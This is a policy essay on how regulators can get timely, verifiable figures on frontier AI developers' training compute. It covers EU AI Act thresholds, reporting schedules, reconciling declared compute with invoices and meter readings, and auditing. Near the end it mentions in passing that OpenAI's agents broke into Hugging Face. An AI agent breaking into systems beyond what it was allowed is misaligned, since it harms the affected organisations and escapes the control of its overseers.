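A week later, on 2 November, Anthropic added results up to 30 September, which cut the lag to 33 days. ChannelNews' *Anthropic : 33 milliards de dollars de revenus et 104 milliards de pertes* (2026) reports that an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Compute spending grew by a factor of roughly 1.78 between the two quarters, close to the assumed 1.7.

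Some people accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results by leaving them out of the October version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks 26 days was too short to prepare full statements to the standard of a prospectus. SEC rules generally require the figures in a prospectus to be less than 135 days old when it takes effect. The June figures would have been 142 days old by 19 November, when the shares began trading, so Anthropic had to add newer ones anyway.

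A regulator that received quarterly reports 30 days after each quarter would have more recent figures than readers of the October filing, but only slightly more recent for work done early in the quarter. The work in each report would be between 30 and about 120 days old. If the quantity grew fivefold a year, it would have risen by 14% since the last day of the quarter and by about 70% since the first.

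### How quickly do the figures go out of date?

Fivefold is the top of the range in Erben and colleagues' estimate that training compute for notable AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. It is uncertain whether that pace has continued. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports more recent growth, but in one company's spending. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses for the nine months to September 2026 were 329% higher than a year before, or 4.3 times as large. At that rate, they would rise 1.6-fold in 118 days.

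A leading model's advantage can also disappear within a few months. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1, about four months after OpenAI previewed it. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models with public weights trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. According to Amodei, the gap between the leading American developers was no longer than that in September 2026. Annual figures could therefore arrive after the lead has changed several times, and quarterly figures after it has changed perhaps once.

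When growth is steady, a regulator can extrapolate from old figures. Extrapolation fails when a developer opens a new cluster, starts an unusually large run or moves chips from serving customers to research. A regulator enforcing a limit on pace would most want to know about these changes.

### Speed or audit?

If an audit adds 60 days and a developer's compute use is growing fivefold a year, it will rise by 30% during the audit. An official who wants to know the developer's current compute use would be better off with an unaudited figure, as long as its error was less than 30%.

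An early report of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was close to the filed figure. According to Mowshowitz, Bloomberg put revenue at $16.8 billion before the amended filing, which showed $16.96 billion, about 1% more. Profit was harder to compare, because the early report gave an adjusted operating margin of 11% and the filing showed an operating loss. Revenue is a fairly simple total, as are chip-hours. The split between safety and capability research depends on more judgement, so an early version of it deserves less trust.

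For fees and fines, the regulator can wait for the audit, because they concern a past period and a company overcharged by mistake has good reason to complain. It could also require a quick total and later an audited one, with an explanation of any difference. The regulator could then spot developers whose early totals were repeatedly too low. Without the later audit, developers could send careless or dishonest figures with little risk.

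### Notices, accounts and requests

A periodic account is due on a fixed date, whether or not anything has happened. A notice is due when an event occurs, such as a decision to start a large run, so it can arrive much sooner. But if no notice arrives, the regulator can't tell whether the developer has no large run or failed to report one. A periodic account that lists no large runs is at least a signed statement for which the developer can be held legally responsible. It also covers experiments and smaller runs that never trigger a notice.

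The US proposal combined the two, since its quarterly reports would have covered planned runs. Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) notes that developers would have had 30 days to answer the government's first questions and only seven days to answer any that followed. But a developer that decided on a run just after filing could have trained for almost three months before its next report, which is long enough to finish some frontier runs.

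Officials can also ask for information when they need it. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Each request sets its own deadline. The AI Office relies mainly on informal talks with developers and uses its formal powers where talks fail, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026). This route can be quick, but only once officials know there is something to ask about.

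### What can a developer know before training?

Erben and colleagues divide a developer's growing knowledge of a run into six points:

| Point in development | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the hardware | 3 to 12 months before training | Rough size of the model; most compute available |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | Design, amount of data, preliminary training plan |
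| Small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested design and settings |
| Committing the chips | Days to 2 weeks before | Final plan and a reliable compute estimate |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months later | Final compute for the run |

The earliest information is vague but useful, because the hardware limits how large a run can be. A hypothetical cluster of 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 120 days at 40% utilisation. A regulator that knew about the cluster a year ahead could tell that a run of that size was possible, but not whether the developer planned one.

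The compute estimate becomes reliable shortly before training. Hardware failures during the run should not change it much. When Meta trained Llama 3, chips failed about every three hours, but the failures lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%. A change of plan could matter far more, so a developer that postpones or extends a run should have to update its notice.

During training, the developer can replace its forecast with measurements. After training, it knows the final compute and can test what the model does.

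### A proposal for three notices

Erben and colleagues propose that a developer notify the regulator once it has decided how much compute to use for a training run, send more detail when training is complete, and report again when the model is final. The first notice would cover the cluster, its expected utilisation, the calculation behind the compute estimate, the shortest and longest likely duration, and the planned dates.

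The study is inconsistent about when the early notice would come. According to one passage in its summary, developers would be reasonably certain of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before the main run. According to another, they would settle how much compute to use three to four weeks before. The table in the main text, reproduced in part above, gives days to two weeks.

These differences matter because EU law requires notice "without delay" but allows up to two weeks. If a developer knows four weeks ahead, it must notify the Commission at least two weeks before training starts. If it knows only one week ahead, it could notify the Commission a week after training starts. A regulator that wanted to check security before a run would need a deadline counted back from the start date.

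The notice would come later still if the developer waited until the model crossed the threshold. A 90-day run that uses 10²⁶ FLOP at a steady rate passes 10²⁵ on day nine, so a notice sent two weeks later would arrive on day 23. In its guidelines, the Commission tries to prevent this by telling developers to estimate the total compute before the main run and to notify if the estimate is above the threshold.

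A short delay does less harm when the regulator is using the figures to prepare tests. Erben and colleagues give the example of a regulator that needs four weeks to prepare an evaluation. Even notice on the first day of a two-month training run would leave it enough time. They add that a regulator could ask developers to predict a model's test results. Poor predictions would suggest that the developer didn't understand how the model would behave, which is worth knowing before a long run begins.

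### When training never quite ends

This timetable assumes a training run has a beginning and an end. Developers may instead keep updating one model, so its compute builds up gradually. They may also add a lot of further training to an existing model, which removes the need to design a new one and shortens the planning period.

For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring developers to give notice when they commit to a programme that they expect to cross the threshold within a set period. For example, a hypothetical model that has used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gains 10²⁴ a month will reach a threshold of 10²⁵ in four months. Its developer would have to give notice now if the period were six months, but could wait a month if it were three.

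One notice would still not be enough. The Commission's guidelines treat later training by the same developer as part of the same model, so the model's total training compute keeps rising after it crosses the threshold and could grow tenfold without crossing another. A rule could require a new notice each time the total doubled, or the regulator could collect a running total every month or quarter. Periodic accounts suit continuous training better than notices because nobody has to identify when a run began.

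### Revising the threshold

Even with current figures, a regulator may still be applying an outdated rule. The EU's lawmakers agreed on the 10²⁵ threshold in December 2023. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that models posing systemic risk were developed by "a handful of companies". By April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) was reporting that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

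Erben and colleagues advised raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how far the compute needed for a given ability has fallen. In the main text, they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, because technical breakthroughs can happen between scheduled reviews. The summary combines the two approaches, with regular reviews and the option to call another if something changes.

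Their case for frequent reviews is strong if the aim is to cover only the leading models. At four- to fivefold yearly growth, the largest runs become ten times as large in 17 to 20 months. If that trend has continued, a threshold raised to 10²⁶ in mid-2025 would be due for another tenfold increase around the start of 2027. Forecasts of the number of models are too uncertain to replace the reviews. The study's own forecast for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

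Frequent rule changes make planning harder for developers, because a rule could change in the middle of a run. The study therefore suggests publishing a range of likely future thresholds. It also warns that companies may time their projects around predictable reviews, or disclose information selectively to influence the result.

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure that updates parts of a law without passing a new one. In its 2024 explanation, the Commission said it "may" do this. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the AI Act as requiring the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, though the Commission would still judge when that is.

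No known delegated act had changed the threshold by early December 2026. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July postponed rules for high-risk systems but did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). On 16 November the AI Office presented the Act's advisory forum with a review of technical developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The review could supply evidence for a new threshold.

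Even a prompt decision would take time to have an effect. Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows 1.5-fold in three months and 2.2-fold in six. If reviews were held twice a year, a change from one review might take effect just as the next began.

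Setting the threshold by formula could avoid some of this delay. Erben and colleagues consider a threshold that automatically stays at a tenth of the largest known training run. Developers would then be less certain of the threshold when planning a run, and a company could move it for everyone by revealing or concealing a very large run. Mandatory compute accounts would make such runs harder to conceal.

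## Can the figures be checked?

A regulator checking a developer's figures has to test what the developer declares and find out whether it left anything out. The regulator can check a declared training run against the records of that run. Finding an undeclared run requires more information, because the regulator has to know how many chips the developer had and account for what all of them did.

### What a financial audit can confirm

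Financial auditors can confirm that a developer paid for computing. They compare the invoice with the contract and the bank payment, and can ask the cloud company to confirm the amount. But the bill for 10 million chip-hours could be the same whether the chips trained a model, served customers or stood idle.

Even an auditor who knew that the chips were working could not calculate from the bill how many operations they performed. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. For 10 million hours on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the total would be 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP at 1% utilisation and 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 90%.

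### Six checks

| Check | Record needed | Who holds it | Likely error | Legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the two compute estimates | Chip-hours and utilisation; parameters and tokens | Developer | 1.4-fold on average, sometimes twofold | State laws in the US don't require the figures |
| Match job logs to cloud invoices | Scheduler logs; bills | Developer; cloud company | Small for chip-hours, large for operations | Customer confidentiality; data centres abroad |
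| Compare electricity use with chip-hours | Meter readings; power draw of each type of chip | Data centre operator | Depends on what else the meter covers | EU law accepts estimates from developers that don't know their energy use |
| Register large clusters | Size, location, owner and main users | Owners, cloud companies, chip sellers | Misses unregistered clusters; doesn't cover their use | No such duty in the EU or the three states |
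| Outside audit | All of the above, plus interviews | Mostly the developer | Depends on access and sample size | Contracts that limit access and publication |
| Protected reports by employees | What staff have seen | Employees | Mistaken reports; silence proves nothing | Confidentiality agreements; gaps in protection |

The figures for the two compute estimates come from Erben and colleagues. The other entries on error are judgements.

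### Testing a declared figure

Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. For smaller gaps, the regulator could ask the developer to justify each input. But both estimates rest on the developer's own numbers, which it could falsify to make the estimates agree. The regulator therefore needs at least one record from somebody else.

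A cloud company has records of how many AI chips a customer rented, for how long and on what kind of network. A customer that rented tens of thousands of connected AI chips was probably training a large model, and an official can use these records to calculate the most compute the run could have used. The evidence is weaker when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm, as at Google, or when one owns part of the other.

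About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would often need a foreign government's help to obtain these records. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud companies for data as proof of compliance. Financial auditors already get similar confirmations from their clients' banks.

Electricity use is better evidence of whether chips were running than of how many operations they performed, because power draw also depends on the number format, memory traffic and cooling. A building's meter covers much more than the chips, while metering each chip precisely could require redesigning the servers. Baker and colleagues suggest metering the power supply to each server as one way to count chip-hours.

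The regulator could also test the finished model and estimate its training compute from its scores. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that developers report as clearly below a threshold. A distilled model could score as if it had used far more compute than it did, so a high score would be a reason to ask questions but wouldn't prove that the report was false.

### Looking for undeclared work

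The usual method is to subtract the declared jobs from the clusters' capacity. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (invented figures). In 30 days they supply 72 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for 95%, 3.6 million chip-hours remain. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the remaining compute from two such months would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A 5% tolerance would therefore be too loose here, although financial auditors often regard errors below about 5% of profit as too small to matter.

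An honest developer can also fail this test. If it declares its jobs in FLOP, the official has to assume a utilisation rate to convert the FLOP into chip-hours. If the official assumes 50% and the developer achieved 40%, a fifth of its chip-hours will look unexplained. The developer can avoid this problem by declaring both chip-hours and FLOP for each job.

Subtraction works only for clusters the regulator knows about. A register of clusters could draw on owners' filings, sellers' records of large chip sales and public announcements. Cloud companies could also identify their largest customers, as banks do under money-laundering rules. Erben and colleagues also mention satellite images and energy tracking, but they consider these methods intrusive and would keep them for high-risk cases of persistent suspected fraud.

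Employees may know about work that doesn't appear in any record. Large AI projects involve hundreds of people, and an engineer who knows of no violation may still notice that a filing lists only half the chips a job used. Rewards can encourage employees to report what they know. Baker and colleagues note that the SEC awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, with each award worth 10% to 30% of the fines that the whistleblower's information helped to produce.

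The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. In California, SB 53's protections mainly cover staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant or cluster engineer might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A rule on compute accounts should explicitly cover these employees.

### A reconciliation

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. It calculated this from the number of parameters and training tokens. The cloud invoice lists 10 million chip-hours, and the electricity meter shows 12.6 gigawatt-hours. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the developer reports 40% utilisation, and a chip in training draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. These figures are invented.

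| Record | Chip-hours | Compute at 40% utilisation, if all of it trained the model |
|---|---|---|
| Declared total | 6.25 million | 0.90 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Electricity | 9.0 million | 1.30 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Invoice | 10.0 million | 1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The largest figure is 1.6 times the smallest, a difference that could arise without dishonesty. But the declared total is below the threshold, and the other two figures are above it.

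The auditor should first check that the records cover the same dates and machines. The invoice may include a week before the run started, and the meter may include another customer's servers. The auditor should also check the peak speed, because using the 8-bit figure for a run in 16-bit numbers would double the hardware estimate. The 40% may be hardware utilisation, which includes the recomputation that the EU's rule leaves out.

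If all of that is in order, the auditor can use the logs to subtract chip time that went to other work:

| Invented figures | Million chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| On the invoice | 10.0 | Cloud company's bill |
| Idle or under repair | −1.0 | Maintenance logs |
| Serving customers | −1.0 | Traffic logs |
| Discarded experiments | −1.1 | Job logs and the developer's reasons |
| Left for the model | 6.9 | |
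| Needed for the declared total | −6.25 | Calculation at 40% utilisation |
| Unexplained | 0.65 | |

Slightly lower utilisation would explain the rest. At 36%, the declared training would take 6.9 million chip-hours. Restarts after hardware failures could lower the average that much, and the auditor can check this by comparing the number of tokens processed with the time taken.

The meter reading weakly supports this explanation. Suppose chips draw 1.4 kilowatts when training, 1 when serving customers and 0.4 when idle. The cluster would have used 12.6 gigawatt-hours if the unexplained chips were training, and just under 12 if they were idle. The reading matches the first figure, but it would also fit idle chips if training chips drew 1.49 kilowatts.

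The declared total therefore looks accurate, as long as the developer was right to leave out the experiments. The experiments used 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 36% utilisation. Including them would raise the model's total to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold.

### Disputes about categories

Better measurement can't settle whether those experiments should count towards the model, and the same is true of much other work. For example, a developer that tries out a new chatbot on a million users to learn what to train next is both serving customers and doing research.

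Safety work can be hard to separate from capability work, as with the safety-spending promises. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Goodfire, a lab that studies how AI models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. This could count as either safety or capability work.

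It can also be unclear where one model ends and the next begins. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. In an invented example, a developer finishes three such runs of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. All three models are below the EU's threshold if each run starts from scratch, but if each continues the previous one, the final model has used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and is above it.

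Itemised reports narrow these disputes. If the experiments in the reconciliation have their own line, an official can add them to the total and see that the model crosses the threshold. The two sides then need to argue only about that line. If the total were well below the threshold with or without the experiments, they could leave the question open.

Justifications help most if developers write them when a job starts. A short note could give the job's purpose, the model it is for and the person who approved it. This would make it harder for a developer to choose a category later to get a convenient total, and would let an auditor check whether the developer treated similar jobs alike. Developers could also label a job "mixed" and explain how they divided it between categories.

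Auditors can't read every note, so they would check a sample. If 10 of 200 randomly chosen jobs have the wrong label, the error rate is about 5%, plus or minus three percentage points. Cutting the margin to one point takes a sample of about 1,800 jobs. Auditors should sample large jobs more heavily, because mislabelling one training run matters more than mislabelling hundreds of small tests.

### Independent auditors in 2026

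There is no known completed audit of a frontier developer's compute total or of its spending on particular models. Accountants audit companies' annual accounts, such as OpenAI's for 2025, but these audits confirm only company-wide spending.

The closest completed work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It found that progress on benchmarks had roughly doubled in speed in a year, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. However, METR was studying a trend and did not certify any compute totals, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If Anthropic had filed compute totals under one counting rule, an official could have tested the finding about compute independently.

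OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers four research organisations, METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their subjects, which include hidden misbehaviour by models, monitoring and OpenAI's own safety tests, but not compute or spending. Assessors may see source code and training data, which an auditor of compute would also want.

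Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should know how much computing hardware a company has and how it divides it between development and deployment. If a company can't account for its own compute, they write, it may not understand its own activities or may be trying to mislead the auditor. They propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can do |
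|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks | Examine one system with limited internal information |
| 2 | Months | Examine company practices, internal documents and staff |
| 3 | Years | Investigate any area of concern |
| 4 | Continuous | Look for active deception, with full knowledge of the company's hardware |

Of the four audit levels, the first is described as the best of current practice. Audits at the first two levels can find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud, and audits at the last two are not yet feasible. A basic check of a declared compute total might be possible at level two, but assurance that the total leaves nothing out would need level three or four.

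Qualified auditors are scarce. Maurice Chiodo, who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role in the development team (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). A compute audit would need an accountant for the invoices, an engineer for the cluster logs and a researcher who can judge what a computing job was for. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, with specialist endorsements, and creating a body to supervise them like the one that oversees American financial auditors.

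The volume of records is another problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, outside investigators had six days on site. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. Cluster logs are more orderly than agents' messages, so software could do more of the adding up, but people would still have to judge the categories.

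Auditors also depend on the companies they examine. METR accepts donations but no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A commercial auditor would face more pressure because there are so few frontier developers that losing one client could cost it much of its income. The regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor and paying it from a fee on all developers.

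OpenAI's control over access to its employees further limits checking. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee contacts Apollo Research without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This arrangement may protect secrets, but it would discourage an employee from reporting a false compute figure.

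### Trade secrets and the risk of a central store

A competitor could learn from a detailed ledger when a developer's next model is due, how large it is and which methods are getting more compute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also defended the METR redactions on safety grounds, writing that explaining what drives the company's progress could help others go faster.

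This argument is stronger for methods than for totals. A competitor learns little about how to train a model from being told that it took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but would learn far more from a list of every experiment with its purpose and chip-hours.

Collecting every developer's ledger in one place would give spies and criminals a single target. The combined ledgers could also show them which data centres to attack. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even basic facts such as location and computing capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information.

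The simplest protection is to collect less. The public could see whether a model is above a threshold, and the regulator could hold itemised totals. Auditors would read the job logs at the developer's offices, with the most sensitive records open to only a few of them. METR has already used part of this approach by reading a private version of a published report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

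Any such system needs limits on redaction. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has said it won't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and OpenAI's terms are similar. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. A compute auditor should be free to publish at least whether the declared total is accurate, and within what margin.

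Developers could also file a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with the regulator. This is a short code calculated from the file, and changing even one entry produces a different code. The regulator can't read the logs from the fingerprint, but an auditor who later sees them can tell whether anyone has altered them since it was filed. The auditor can't use it to tell whether the entries were true when they were recorded.

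Confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips, could let an auditor run an agreed program on private logs and see only the result. The UN board cautions that this is probably not secure against every government. Its brief also describes power meters that detect tampering, and future chips that could provide evidence of the work they do. Estimates of what chip-based checks between rival states would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A domestic regulator can start without such checks because it can send inspectors and punish false statements.

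The AI Act also requires authorities to delete the data they collect once they no longer need it for the original purpose. This reduces the damage from a breach, but it could prevent the regulator from keeping the years of records it would need to test new thresholds. A law requiring uniform accounts would have to name testing new thresholds as one of their purposes and specify how long the regulator may keep them.
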